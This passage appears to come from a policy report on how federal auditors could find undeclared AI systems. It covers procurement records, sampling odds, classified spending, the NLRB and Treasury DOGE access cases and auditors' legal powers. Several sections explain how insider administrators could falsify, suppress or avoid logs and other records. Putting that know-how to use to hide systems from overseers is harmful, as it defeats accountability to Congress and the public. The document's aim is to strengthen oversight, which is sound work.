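| Appropriation | Act of Congress | Account, amount, broad purpose | Individual purchases |
| Apportionment | OMB document | Amount available, sometimes conditions | Vendors and products |
| Obligation | Contract or order | Vendor, price, often a list of items | What the vendor buys to do the work |
| Payment | Voucher and invoice | Payee, amount, date, sometimes items | What the agency uses the items for |
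| Publication | USAspending.gov | Vendor, amount, category, short description | List of items |

An auditor is therefore most likely to recognise a GPU purchase from the order and the invoice, which the agency holds. AI services are harder to recognise, even in those records. GAO found that a vendor had added an unrequested chatbot to software GSA had bought for tracking building maintenance. An auditor who searched GSA's stated requirements for mentions of AI would have missed it.

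Subcontracts are even harder to trace. GAO estimated that about 70% of one type of small-business research award involved a subcontractor or consultant, but only 10% of the awards it reviewed had any subcontract information on USAspending.gov. The entries that do appear can be badly wrong. Arkin mentions one for a single subaward of $1 quintillion, thousands of times the size of the US economy.

### How auditors trace spending

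An inspector general would probably begin with the accounts that pay for computing, then add research, contractor support and general administration, because any of them could be used to buy a server. The inspector general would then choose which payments to examine. The U.S. Code's *Auditing and Settling Accounts* subchapter lets agencies check their own vouchers by statistical sampling, and the DATA Act of 2014 required inspectors general to sample the data their agencies send to USAspending.gov.

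Sampling is a good way to estimate how common errors are, but a poor way to find one unusual purchase. If an agency makes N payments, k of them are for a hidden system, and the auditor examines n payments at random, the chance of picking at least one of the k is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

Suppose the agency makes 20,000 payments a year and the auditor examines a random sample of 400. If the agency bought a server with one payment, there is a 2% chance that the sample includes that payment. If it rented the server and paid monthly, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 12 payments would be about 22%.

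Auditors can also select payments in proportion to their value. If they made 400 selections from $1 billion, or one for every $2.5 million, a $500,000 server would have a 20% chance of selection, and any payment of $2.5 million or more would certainly be selected. A targeted search is better still. If only 1,000 of the payments went to companies that sell computing, auditors could examine all of them, though they would miss a server bought through a company that mainly does something else.

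Once auditors have selected a payment, they have to find out what it bought. The usual method is to match the order with the delivery record and then with a serial number in the agency's equipment register. Working in the other direction, from a machine in the server room back to its order, can reveal equipment that the agency never registered. Tracing equipment this way depends on the agency keeping a register. The Department of Defense Inspector General (1996) and the CIA's inspector general found that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates US spy satellites, had no programme for tracking its property.

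For its 2026 review of how agencies buy AI, GAO examined 13 acquisitions and 44 related contracts and agreements. It found the civilian acquisitions mainly through the public inventories and news reports, and chose the Defense Department's from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. One civilian use was not in the public inventory, and GAO learned of it because the agency's leadership suggested it. This was a sensible way to study purchasing, but an auditor looking for undeclared systems would have to start with the contracts and check each one against the inventory.

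Auditors can make that kind of comparison without help from the people whose claims they are checking. In August 2026, GAO published a review of the savings DOGE claimed. GAO compared DOGE's public list with USAspending.gov and other federal databases, and interviewed officials at the agencies concerned. DOGE did not respond to GAO's requests.

### Money that moves between agencies

The Economy Act lets one agency pay another to do work for it, so the agency that buys a server may not be the one whose appropriation paid for it. DOGE's funding is an example. ProPublica found in apportionment records that the administration had set aside more than $39 million for DOGE in its first month, including $14 million for a "software modernization initiative". The total was easy to see because DOGE had its own Treasury account. But a ProPublica reporter said in KUNC's *How is DOGE funded* (2025) that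 much of the money had come through the Economy Act, and that the records did not show which agencies were paying or exactly what for.

To learn that, an auditor needs the agreements between the agencies. American Oversight's *USDA Records Reflecting DOGE Economy Act Funding Transfers* (2025) contains five that the group obtained from the Agriculture Department through a records request. They cover temporary transfers of staff to the department, so they are unlikely to show what equipment or software anyone bought. An IG who audits only the paying agency may see just a transfer for "technology services" and would need the other agency's orders to see what the money bought, but GAO can examine both agencies.

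### One server and one data centre

Suppose a benefits agency with a $1 billion budget buys an eight-GPU server for $500,000 as part of a $3 million order for computer equipment. The appropriation covers the agency's general running costs, and the apportionment divides those costs by quarter, but neither mentions the server. USAspending.gov shows only the whole order, as $3 million of computer equipment. The order and the invoice both list the server, so an inspector general who reads either could identify it in minutes.

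If a contractor bought the same server for a $40 million claims-processing contract, the purchase would appear only in the contractor's accounts, just as GPUs rented by a contractor appear only on the contractor's cloud bill.

By contrast, a data centre for the 576-server deployment described earlier would cost about $400 million, assuming $112 million for land, construction and power equipment on top of about $288 million for the servers. The agency would probably have to ask Congress for money to build it, and the project would involve a construction company, a power utility and a server supplier. Many of the payments would exceed $2.5 million, so an auditor who sampled by value would be sure to select them.

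The agency could instead contract a company to build the data centre and supply the computing. The auditor would almost certainly notice a contract for the $172 million a year calculated earlier, but its description might be as vague as "IT services".

### Spending that is harder to trace

Classification hides spending as early as the appropriation. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* explains that the Defense Department's budget contains most intelligence programmes without identifying them. A 1996 commission report published by the Government Printing Office says that Congress also appropriated the CIA's money to the Defense Department, which passed it on. The government now publishes annual totals for intelligence, but these are in the tens of billions of dollars and too broad to help find a server. Auditors and congressional staff with the right clearances can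 see much more.

Some spending has no ordinary voucher, only an official's certification that the government spent the money properly. The U.S. Code's *Auditing expenditures approved without vouchers* section lets GAO check that such spending was lawful and really took place. But the President can exempt sensitive intelligence and law enforcement transactions, and the section doesn't affect the CIA's separate authority. The House and Senate intelligence committees may review what GAO can't. OMB once had to give Congress and GAO a yearly list of the accounts that might contain this kind of spending, but that duty ended in 2000, so an auditor may first have to work out which accounts to examine.

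Other transaction agreements are a much larger gap in the public data. These legally binding agreements are exempt from many of the rules for ordinary contracts, and the Defense Department uses them to develop new technology. In July 2025, it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. GAO's *Governmentwide Contracting* (2025) reports that agencies spent $18.4 billion through such agreements in fiscal year 2024, none of which is in the government's contract totals. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the Defense Department reported $77.5 billion of them on SAM.gov but not on USAspending.gov. OMB and the Treasury disagree about whether agencies have to report them on USAspending.gov.

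An auditor who knows to check SAM.gov can find this money fairly easily. Following a project past the prototype stage is harder. GAO found that the department does not systematically track the ordinary contracts that result from these agreements, so an auditor could follow an AI system through development and then lose track of it when the department began using it.

Gifts bypass most of the chain. If a company donates a server, the agency has no order, invoice or payment for it. Agencies generally need permission from Congress to accept gifts, so there should be a record of the acceptance, and the server should be in the equipment register. A free trial may leave no acceptance record or register entry.

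The Defense Department also has trouble with its ordinary accounts. In November 2026, it failed its ninth annual financial audit in a row, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). Of its 25 separately audited parts, 14 passed, up from 11 the year before, and they hold 56% of the department's assets. The department has 149 financial management systems, some with 50-year-old code. It aims to pass as a whole in fiscal year 2028.

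Financial auditors check whether the accounts give a fair picture of what an organisation owns, owes and spends. Failing the audit therefore doesn't mean that the money is missing, and the department could pass without declaring its AI. An entry for a $500,000 server would be correct if it showed the right price in the right account, whether or not the server ran a secret model. Better accounts would mainly help an auditor who was already looking for AI, because there would be fewer systems to search and fewer errors to explain.

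### The headquarters that surprised the Senate

Large sums of money at the NRO have twice surprised its overseers in Congress. The first time, the money was for the agency's headquarters in Chantilly, Virginia. The NRO bought the land in November 1990 with a subsidiary of the defence company Rockwell acting as the buyer, because the government kept the agency's existence secret until September 1992. *Westfields* (Moreno, 2015), an account in the NRO's own journal, is sympathetic to the agency but draws on congressional hearings and an official review.

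Congress knew that the NRO was planning a building. The NRO's director wrote 22 letters to congressional committees about it, and a briefing in November 1992 put the cost at $186 million. But the agency included the cost in its "base" budget for existing operations and did not present the building as a new project. The director later said that committee members could easily have looked at separate pieces of the budget without seeing what they added up to.

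In January 1994, a Senate committee staffer on the way to Dulles Airport saw the NRO's construction site. According to a magazine article that Moreno cites, the staffer already knew that there were four buildings but had not realised how big they were. The committee sent staff to audit the project, and the NRO gave them a cost estimate of $347 million. In August, three years and nine months after the NRO bought the land, President Clinton declassified the buildings and the senators made them public, giving the price as $310 million.

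The Senate committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, believed that the NRO had hidden the project, while the House committee's chairman said it had made no effort to do so. A joint review by the Defense Department and the CIA found no intent to mislead Congress and judged the construction costs reasonable, but it also found that the NRO had broken budget guidelines by not listing the building as a new initiative. The review was not fully independent, since both organisations oversaw the NRO. Even by the review's account, Congress had most of the information but nobody had added it up.

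### The unspent billions

Questions about the building led Senate investigators to look more closely at the NRO's accounts. *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund* (Los Angeles Times, September 1995) reported that the agency had built up more than $1 billion in unspent money without telling its supervisors or Congress. Congress had paid for satellites years in advance, and the NRO had spent the money more slowly than planned. CIA director John Deutch said that an inquiry had found nothing illegal, and appointed a new chief financial officer to examine the accounts.

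The total kept growing as that officer worked through them. By May 1996, according to a House debate in the Congressional Record, it had risen from $1 billion to $2 billion and then to $4 billion, and the House committee was still trying to establish the exact figure. Representative Norman Dicks blamed "lousy bookkeeping". Representative Barney Frank thought the agency had been clever, because it had been allowed to spend much of the surplus on other things. The government had already dismissed the NRO's director and deputy director, as The Spokesman-Review reported that February.

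These cases show that people with access to classified accounts can uncover very large sums, even at one of the government's most secretive agencies. They are poor evidence that the same people could find a hidden AI model. At $500,000 per server, the building cost as much as 620 servers, and the unspent money would have bought 8,000. The first investigation, which led to the second, also started only because people could see a million square feet of offices beside a main road, whereas a single server fits in an existing rack.

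The second case is an even weaker precedent because the investigators found money that the NRO had not spent. Unspent money stays in an account, where a new finance chief can find it. Once an agency has paid for a server, that money is no longer in the account, and an investigator would have to find one payment among thousands.

Congress responded to the headquarters affair by requiring intelligence agencies to clearly identify any construction project costing more than $750,000, according to the Congressional Record (1994). That rule should make it harder for an agency to build a data centre without Congress noticing, but it would not apply to a $500,000 server installed in an existing room.

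## What an insider with administrative access can alter

Investigators found the NRO's unspent money because the agency's financial accounts still showed it. Every other way of finding undeclared AI also depends on genuine records, but the people best placed to hide a model often keep those records. An administrator can change a system's settings, user accounts and logs, and so may be able to delete the evidence of a model run as easily as start one. How much an administrator can hide depends on what their account controls and who else recorded the same activity.

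### Three levels of access

A server administrator controls the software on one machine, and can install a model, delete the logs stored there and influence the readings the machine sends elsewhere. The administrator does not normally control the switch that carries the server's traffic or the meter on its power cable.

A cloud administrator controls what the agency rents from a cloud company, including which machines exist, how staff label the charges and which activity the agency logs. Some administrators have far more power than others. Daniel Berulis, a cloud engineer at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), described the levels of access there in a sworn declaration attached to Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). The highest role Berulis could request lasted at most an hour, and each request needed a reason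 and approval. Above it was an "owner" role that controlled every resource and log and could hide a machine's existence from lower-ranking administrators. In Berulis's view, only Microsoft could stop an owner who misused that role. Auditors normally got a much weaker, read-only account. Microsoft's names for these roles don't quite match Berulis's, but the large cloud services all distinguish temporary, supervised access from unrestricted control.

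A facility administrator controls a building's power distribution, network cabling, cameras and door locks. The administrator is often a facilities manager who can't log into the servers. They could interfere with a meter the agency owns, but not with the power company's meter.

In a large department, these people probably work in different offices, so several of them would have to cooperate to hide a model from all their records. In a small agency, one or two people may have most of the access. Berulis's declaration mentions only one other cloud administrator on the team.

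### Who keeps each record

An insider can falsify a record, suppress it by deleting it or switching off the recording, or avoid it by running the model somewhere the record doesn't cover. A falsified record is the most dangerous for an auditor because nothing appears to be missing. A suppressed record usually leaves a gap, and avoiding one record often creates another elsewhere.

The table shows which of these an agency's own administrators can do. "No" means that access to the agency's systems is not enough, assuming the outside record-keeper is honest.

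| Signal | Record-keeper | Can an insider change it? | Can an insider suppress it? | When does the record not exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip telemetry | The server's own software | Yes, with server access | Yes, with server access | The model runs on another machine |
| Agency logs | The agency's IT staff | Yes, with access to the system that stores them | Yes, with the same access | The system has no logging |
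| External meter | The auditor | No | With facility access, but the auditor would see the gap | The machine has no meter |
| Vendor usage log | The cloud company | No | No | The model runs outside that company's cloud |
| Upstream traffic records | The internet provider or CISA | No | No | The traffic stays inside the building |
| Utility bill | The power company | No | No | The model runs in another building |
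| Treasury payment | The Treasury | No | No | Somebody else pays, or nobody does |

The top two rows contain the most detailed evidence, and an insider can falsify both. The earlier detection rates for disguised training all assume genuine readings, so they are of little use for judging telemetry from a dishonest administrator. An electricity bill is much harder to falsify, but a single server may not show up on it.

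The vendor's usage log is the main exception, because it is detailed and the agency cannot alter it. It may therefore be easier to prove that an undeclared model ran in a rented cloud than in the agency's own server room, if the auditor can find the account.

An outside record can be accurate and still mislead, because the agency supplies some of the information in it, such as the labels on a cloud bill and the certification behind a Treasury payment. An auditor should therefore take quantities from outside records but check the descriptions the agency supplied.

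### The disclosure at the labour board

Insiders are alleged, in unusual detail, to have removed records of this kind at the NLRB, a small agency that investigates unfair labour practices and runs union elections. Nobody has shown that the events involved an AI model, but they are a useful test because an auditor looking for one would use the disputed records.

Berulis swore that a senior IT official had passed on instructions for the agency to give owner-level accounts to the DOGE staff who arrived on or about 3 March 2025, and to keep no record of creating those accounts. Someone suggested using the weaker auditor accounts instead, but that was not open to discussion.

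Two days later, Berulis found that a network monitoring tool was off and that a large section of records was missing. Colleagues who had noticed odd activity in the agency's case database could not find the logs for that period either. Several other records had survived:

- The firewall showed a spike in outgoing traffic with no matching rise in incoming traffic. Berulis estimated that about 10 GB had left.
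- DNS requests had risen about tenfold.
- The cloud bill had grown by 8% in a month, although the list of resources showed nothing new.

NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data*, which made the allegations public, reported a 1,000-fold rise in DNS requests, but the sworn figure is safer to use.

The surviving records were mostly totals, and the logs that could have connected those totals to a person were gone. Berulis could tell that something unusual had happened, but not who had done it or which files had left. An auditor looking for a hidden model could easily end up in the same position, with good evidence of a discrepancy but no way to explain it.

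The totals were informative partly because the NLRB is small and its normal activity is predictable. According to Berulis, data almost never leaves the agency's databases directly, so 10 GB stood out. At the agency with 10,000 employees in the earlier example, 10 GB would be 0.1% of a day's traffic and nobody would notice it.

The bill is weaker evidence of a hidden machine than it may seem. Berulis thought someone might have briefly used an expensive resource and then removed it, or moved an existing one to a more expensive use. An 8% rise would cover renting the eight-GPU server in the earlier billing example if the agency's monthly cloud bill were about $306,000, but Berulis gave no dollar amounts. Some of the later billing spikes were for moving data in and out of storage, which fits copying files better than running a model.

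### Other explanations for the missing logs

Some of the missing logs may never have existed. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) reports an accounting firm's examination of the agency's security from October 2024 to May 2025, a period that includes the events Berulis described. The agency had reached only the first of OMB's required logging levels and had missed the 2023 deadlines for the next two. It had also postponed its annual review of accounts with elevated privileges.

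Berulis acknowledged that the agency had too many generic administrator accounts and did not review how people used them, so the unfamiliar administrator accounts could have been old ones that nobody had checked. Berulis also found that a monitoring tool that should have been on was off, and that security rules in place for over a year had been changed without any paperwork. Poor logging is a less convincing explanation for these two findings.

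The accounting firm rated the agency's security programme "effective" and gave its continuous monitoring the highest of five grades, although Berulis's colleagues had concluded in their own meetings that they could not detect an insider in real time and probably could not learn much more about what had already happened. An inspector general who wants to know whether an agency could trace a dishonest administrator should probably test that directly, because a good overall rating is weak evidence that the agency could.

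Berulis wrote that it was impossible to prove what data had left, and called for an investigation. In late March, the agency's head of IT security decided that the matter should go to the government's cyber response team at CISA. Berulis swore that an instruction to drop the report came in early April.

Tim Bearese, the agency's acting press secretary, told NPR that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to the agency's systems, and that an internal investigation had found no breach. Eleven technical experts reviewed Berulis's account for NPR. One of them, former FBI cyber specialist Russ Handorf, found it alarming but said nobody could definitively prove who was responsible without an investigation.

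### What GAO checked

A year later, GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) reported that two DOGE staff assigned to the NLRB had not used its systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. GAO left the period before 16 April to the NLRB's inspector general, who was already investigating it, so the finding neither supports nor contradicts what Berulis said about March. However, NLRB officials contradicted Berulis by telling GAO that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April.

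The two staff had asked for access to seven personnel systems. The agency created accounts that covered two of these, but officials said the pair never collected their laptops. GAO checked the sign-in logs for the accounts they would have used to reach the agency's network and found no sign-ins.

GAO could not check how much access the agency had given DOGE staff within the two systems, because the agency had deleted their accounts there in August 2025. A WIRED article quoted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) describes the deletion as eliminating the records of what DOGE staff had accessed. That overstates the loss, because the sign-in logs for their network accounts survived, and the staff would have needed those accounts to reach the other systems. Agencies also routinely delete the accounts of people who have left.

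The timing was still careless at best. The agency deleted the accounts when GAO and the inspector general were both interested in DOGE's access. GAO had begun its audit in April, and the inspector general had opened an investigation by May (NPR, 2025). An instruction to preserve everything related to DOGE would have taken almost no effort.

The inspector general has not published any findings about March. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2025) lists four open investigations at the end of September 2025, and the office's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists five at the end of March 2026, without describing them. According to the WIRED article, the DOGE investigation was still open in July 2026.

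The office has seven staff positions, including the inspector general's. In December 2025, the agency accepted a $600,000 cut to the office's budget, about a quarter of the $2.3 million requested for fiscal year 2027. The inspector general, Ruth Blevins, objected that the office could not maintain sufficient oversight without the money. But Blevins also reported that the agency had not tried to interfere with the office's independence.

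The delay matters because OMB's current rules let an agency discard many logs after a year. If Microsoft still has its usage log, that log may now be the best way to explain the 8% rise in the bill. The public accounts don't show whether investigators have obtained it.

### Records that survived at the Treasury

The outcome was different at the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which makes most federal payments. GAO also reviewed DOGE's access there, in a 2026 report on the Treasury with the same main title as its NLRB report, *Department of Government Efficiency*. The Treasury report calls the two DOGE staff members employee A and employee B.

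Employee B worked there for about two weeks and could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. Logs showed that from 31 January to 1 February 2025, the bureau had also mistakenly given employee B permission to change data in one of them. Officials said employee B did not log into that system until 5 February, after they had corrected the mistake. GAO found no evidence of any changes to the data.

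The bureau also examined employee B's laptop after the employee resigned. It found that on 30 January the employee had emailed two DOGE staff at another agency a file of foreign aid payments containing the names of more than 350 people. The employee sent the file without approval and included its password in the same email.

Investigators could reconstruct all this because employee B, despite having broad access to payment data, did not administer the systems that recorded that access. Other people kept the logs and controlled the laptop, which recorded what its user did and blocked unauthorised software. Berulis alleged that DOGE staff at the NLRB, by contrast, were to receive control of the logs as well as the data. Who controls the logs probably matters more than the overall quality of an agency's security, since the bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 controls that GAO assessed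 and investigators could still reconstruct what happened.

The evidence existed from the moment employee B sent the email, but nobody looked at it until the employee had left. The bureau's software for preventing data leaks was not set up to catch this kind of message to another federal agency, and staff did not review such messages either.

Employee A left much less evidence. This person had no account in the payment systems and asked bureau staff to open them and show particular data. The logs contain only those staff members' names, and officials could not give GAO a complete list of what employee A had seen. An official who asks a colleague to query an undeclared model would be equally hard to trace, however well the agency protects its logs.

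### Staff who mined cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency miners earn digital coins by running calculations, often around the clock. Government staff who mine at work use hardware and electricity without permission, as someone running an undeclared model might. In the known cases, these miners were often people who looked after the computers.

A Federal Reserve Board employee ran Bitcoin software on one of the Board's servers for about two years, until 2014. When officials asked, the employee denied wrongdoing and later deleted the software remotely. The Board's inspector general and the Federal Reserve's incident response team still proved the employee's involvement through forensic analysis. The employee pleaded guilty and received a $5,000 fine and a year's probation.

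In 2018, state police in Florida arrested an IT manager at the Department of Citrus, where the electricity bill had risen by more than 40% in a few months. The extra power cost only $825, but investigators said the manager had also spent nearly $22,000 on GPUs with a state purchasing card, so the purchase records contained much larger evidence than the utility bill.

Prosecutors in Suffolk County, New York, accused an IT supervisor in 2021 of hiding 46 cryptocurrency mining devices around a county building. At least ten had been running since February, about seven months before the arrest, and prosecutors said the electricity cost more than $6,000. By contrast, when engineers at a Russian nuclear weapons centre connected an isolated supercomputer to the internet in 2018, the connection reportedly alerted the security department immediately.

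Computing time can cost far more than electricity. The National Science Foundation's inspector general reported in 2014 that a researcher had mined bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000 on two universities' supercomputers, which the foundation had helped pay for. The computing time was worth more than $150,000.

These cases show that an insider may not control every record, and that a small operation can still last for months or years. Because they include only known cases, they can't show how often insiders succeed. The miners were acting for themselves, against their employers' wishes, so a manager who learned of a mining machine had good reason to report it. A manager who learns of an undeclared model might have ordered its installation.

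### Why a second record helps

Two records are much better than one if they fail independently. Let p₁ be the chance that the first record reveals a hidden model and p₂ the chance that the second does. The auditor misses the model only if both fail, so the chance of finding it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose an agency's internal traffic logs have a 60% chance of revealing a model in its rented cloud, and the vendor's usage log has a 50% chance. Together they have an 80% chance:

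1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8

If an administrator can falsify the traffic logs, the chance of detection falls to the 50% that the vendor's log provides alone. If the administrator can also falsify the vendor's log, the chance falls to zero, and adding more records that the same person can falsify would not raise it.

| What a dishonest administrator controls | Chance of finding the model |
|---|---|
| Neither record | 80% |
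| The traffic logs only | 50% |
| The vendor's log only | 60% |
| Both records | 0% |

The middle rows may be too pessimistic, because a false record can contradict a true one. If the vendor's log shows a GPU server running all month and the agency's logs show no such server, the disagreement is itself evidence, but an auditor has to compare the two logs to find it. The 8% rise in the NLRB's bill attracted attention in this way, because the list of resources had not grown.

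Records from different offices are not always independent. An agency's spending dashboard and its cloud invoice may both come from the vendor's usage log, so an error in the log would affect both. Before relying on agreement between two records, an auditor should trace each to the device or person that first made the measurement.

Checking a second record also adds false alarms. If each record wrongly points to a hidden model in 2% of audits, and the errors are independent, about 4% of audits will have at least one false alarm. For an annual audit, the benefit of a second record usually outweighs this increase.

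### Safeguards within an agency

The cheapest way to protect a log is to copy each entry elsewhere as soon as the system creates it. People who don't administer the original, such as the inspector general's office or another agency, should control the copy. A dishonest administrator may still be able to stop new entries, but can't alter the copies already sent. Somebody has to monitor the incoming copies and raise an alarm if they suddenly stop.

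OMB's 2021 logging memorandum required agencies' security centres to have central access to logs. That helps against an administrator of one server, but not against an administrator of the central store. The inspector general's 2025 audit recommended that the NLRB meet every level of the memorandum. The memorandum no longer applies, but the underlying weakness may remain.

Dividing duties also makes concealment harder. The person who can rent a GPU server should not be the one who approves the bill, and neither should be able to delete the logs. The NLRB's normal rule for Berulis's own account is a good model, because access required someone else's approval and expired after an hour. Agencies can apply the same rule to their most powerful accounts, and keep a permanent emergency account only under close supervision.

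A small agency may not have enough staff to divide these duties properly. It could ask another agency to hold its log copies, or have the cloud vendor send usage records directly to its inspector general. An inspector general's office with seven positions will probably struggle to read all the records, but it can store them and check them when something seems wrong.

Surprise inspections deal with hardware that an insider might move or switch off before an announced visit. Inspectors can compare the machines in a room with the GPU register and the power readings. If they arrive at random times, on average λ times a year, and recognise an unlisted server on a fraction q of visits, their chance of finding a server that stays in place for t years is:

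P = 1 − e^(−λqt)

Inspectors who visit twice a year and have an 80% chance of recognizing a server on each visit would find it within six months about 55% of the time, and within two years about 96% of the time. They would be much less likely to find one that was there for only a week. In a rented cloud, the equivalent is to ask the vendor, without warning, for a list of every account and machine the agency has at that moment.

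These safeguards preserve evidence long enough for the other methods to be worth using, and they increase the number of people an insider would have to deceive or recruit, but none of them proves that a model ran.

### When leaders give the orders

Leaders can instruct several record-keepers at once. An agency head can order the IT office, the facilities manager and the finance office to cooperate, which makes dividing duties among them much less effective. The table treats the Treasury and CISA as independent of an agency, but they are independent only of its server administrators. Both answer to the President, so a concealment effort with White House support could involve them too.

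Berulis alleges that staff were told to create powerful accounts without records, to stay out of DOGE's way and later to abandon the report to CISA's response team. If that is accurate, nobody needed to defeat the agency's normal approval process, because senior people had told staff not to use it.

Leaders can also weaken the auditors. Even a perfect log is useless if the only people entitled to read it have lost their jobs or can't get a copy. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026), an article on inspectors general, describes cancelled reports and mass firings. Agencies have also tried to avoid giving GAO records for its DOGE reviews, according to the Daily Herald's *Agencies won't hand over records for an investigation into how DOGE accessed data*.

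This is a serious objection, but the number of record-keepers still matters. Suppose a leader needs four of them to cooperate and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all four obey is:

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

There is therefore a 59% chance that at least one refuses. If each has a 95% chance of obeying, that falls to about 19%. Real decisions are not independent, since a frightening dismissal in one office may persuade people in the others to comply. Speaking up can also be risky. Berulis's lawyers said somebody taped a threatening note to his door while they were preparing the disclosure, though nobody has established who did it.

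A server administrator acting alone can delete a log without telling anyone, but a leader who wants it deleted has to tell the administrator, who becomes a witness to the order even by obeying it. The public knows about the alleged instructions at the NLRB because staff repeated them to one another and one of them described them in a sworn statement.

Private companies are the hardest record-keepers for a leader to command. A power company has little reason to falsify a bill for one agency, and a cloud vendor that did so would also have to falsify its own revenue records. A vendor that depends on government contracts might still respond slowly to an auditor's request or interpret it narrowly. It may also be under a lawful secrecy order if the work is classified.

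An auditor can therefore place considerable trust in records from the Treasury, CISA and the agency's other offices when looking for a forgotten server or a system run by an employee acting alone. If the auditor suspects that senior officials are involved, those records are less reliable, and evidence from vendors, utilities and whistleblowers matters more. The auditor should also collect that evidence before telling the agency what the audit is about.

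## Whether auditors can obtain the records

To collect such evidence, an auditor needs a legal right to it and a way to enforce that right. Inspectors general and GAO have broad legal rights of access, but in 2025 and 2026 several agencies refused or ignored GAO's requests. When auditors did gain access to examine agencies' AI, they mostly read documents and questioned staff.

### An inspector general's powers

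The Inspector General Act of 1978 (5 U.S.C. § 406) gives an inspector general timely access to all records and other materials the agency has that relate to the programmes the inspector general oversees. Other laws don't override this right unless they expressly mention inspectors general and limit their access. The right should cover scheduler logs, cloud bills and electricity bills.

Section 406 also lets an IG subpoena documents and electronic data, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. An IG can subpoena a company but not a federal agency. In a search for undeclared AI, the IG could therefore demand a cloud vendor's usage log even if the agency's managers objected.

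A refusal by the agency itself is harder to overcome. The inspector general (IG) must report it to the agency's head, who may have ordered it. The IG can then tell Congress, but the Inspector General Act gives the IG no right to sue the agency.

Section 403 forbids an agency head from stopping an IG's audit, investigation or subpoena, but other sections make exceptions. Section 408 lets the Secretary of Defense stop work that requires information about operational plans, intelligence, some criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Sections 412, 413 and 417 give similar powers to the heads of the Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security departments, and extend to undercover operations and confidential sources. The CIA's director can stop an audit to protect vital national security interests (50 U.S.C. § 3517). Congressional committees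 must be notified in every case, so a block would at least alert Congress that the audit involved something sensitive.

These exceptions could protect a hidden surveillance model, but the head of an ordinary benefits agency has no such power.

### GAO's powers

GAO's main powers are in title 31. Section 717 lets it evaluate a government programme on its own initiative or at the request of a committee with jurisdiction. Section 716 requires agencies to give it information about their activities and finances. If an agency doesn't comply, GAO can go to court, but only in stages:

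1. GAO writes to the agency's head, who has 20 days to respond.
2. If the records still don't arrive, GAO reports the refusal to the President, OMB, the Attorney General, the agency's head and Congress.
3. After another 20 days, GAO can sue in the federal district court in Washington.

GAO can't sue for records about activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another statute specifically keeps from it. The President or OMB's director can also prevent a suit by certifying that the records qualify for FOIA's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

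The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker than the statute suggests. In 2002, GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of an energy task force. The judge dismissed the case because GAO's head, the comptroller general, had not suffered an injury that gave him standing to sue, and GAO did not appeal. That ruling doesn't bind other judges, but any agency GAO sued would surely cite it.

GAO can sometimes seek records from vendors instead. For many kinds of federal contract, 41 U.S.C. § 4706 lets it examine the contractor's records that directly relate to the contract, and 31 U.S.C. § 716 lets it subpoena records it has a right to see. A vendor might still argue that its usage log does not directly relate to the contract.

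Some intelligence spending is almost entirely beyond GAO's reach. Besides the exemptions from voucher audits described earlier (31 U.S.C. § 3524), the CIA can account for some spending with only a certificate from its director (50 U.S.C. § 3510). If the CIA bought a model that way, oversight of the purchase would fall mainly to the intelligence committees and the CIA's own IG, whose audits the director can block.

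### GAO's requests about DOGE

GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, is a good test of these powers. GAO wanted records showing, for example, which systems DOGE staff could enter and what they could do there. A search for undeclared AI would also use these records, though GAO wasn't looking for AI. It spent 18 months on six agencies: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Department of Education, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

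The first four reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, but did not give GAO enough information to determine the extent of that access, such as whether team members could change data. The SBA and Veterans Affairs did not respond to GAO's requests for information about access.

The evidence on security rules was just as incomplete. According to GAO's *DOGE*, the Department of Education supplied signed rules of behaviour for five of its six team members and ignored repeated requests for the sixth. The SEC showed that one team member had a background check in 2017 but would not confirm that the person had passed it.

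Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*, describes the reasons agencies gave for withholding records. NOAA's general counsel doubted that GAO had the authority to conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its most senior minority-party member. The CFPB, the SEC and the Department of Education cited pending litigation or the nature of the information. The CFPB also complained of an "undue burden" and said GAO did not understand how the executive branch manages its staff. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority, but Bracken identifies only NOAA.

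GAO replied that none of these reasons reduced its legal right to the information. It said it had routinely obtained such material, including from these agencies, for earlier cybersecurity audits, and had kept it to the same standard of confidentiality that the law requires of an agency's head.

NOAA's objection has some basis in the text of section 717, which mentions requests from committees but not from ranking members. But the same section lets GAO begin an evaluation on its own initiative, so it is hard to see why it should matter who makes the request. The CFPB had used the litigation argument to avoid an earlier review of its reorganisation, according to regreport.info's *GAO stands by report on reorg status of CFPB* (2026), and GAO had already told it that litigation does not limit GAO's access.

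GAO had similar trouble with its August 2026 report on DOGE staff's training and financial disclosures. It asked 25 agencies for personnel records. MeriTalk reported that nine supplied records covering 64 people, six said nobody met the criteria, and ten supplied nothing or replied too late. The White House answered some questions but provided no documents. GAO still identified nearly 150 other DOGE staff from public information and court filings, according to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*. An auditor could similarly find some undeclared AI through contract announcements and news reports.

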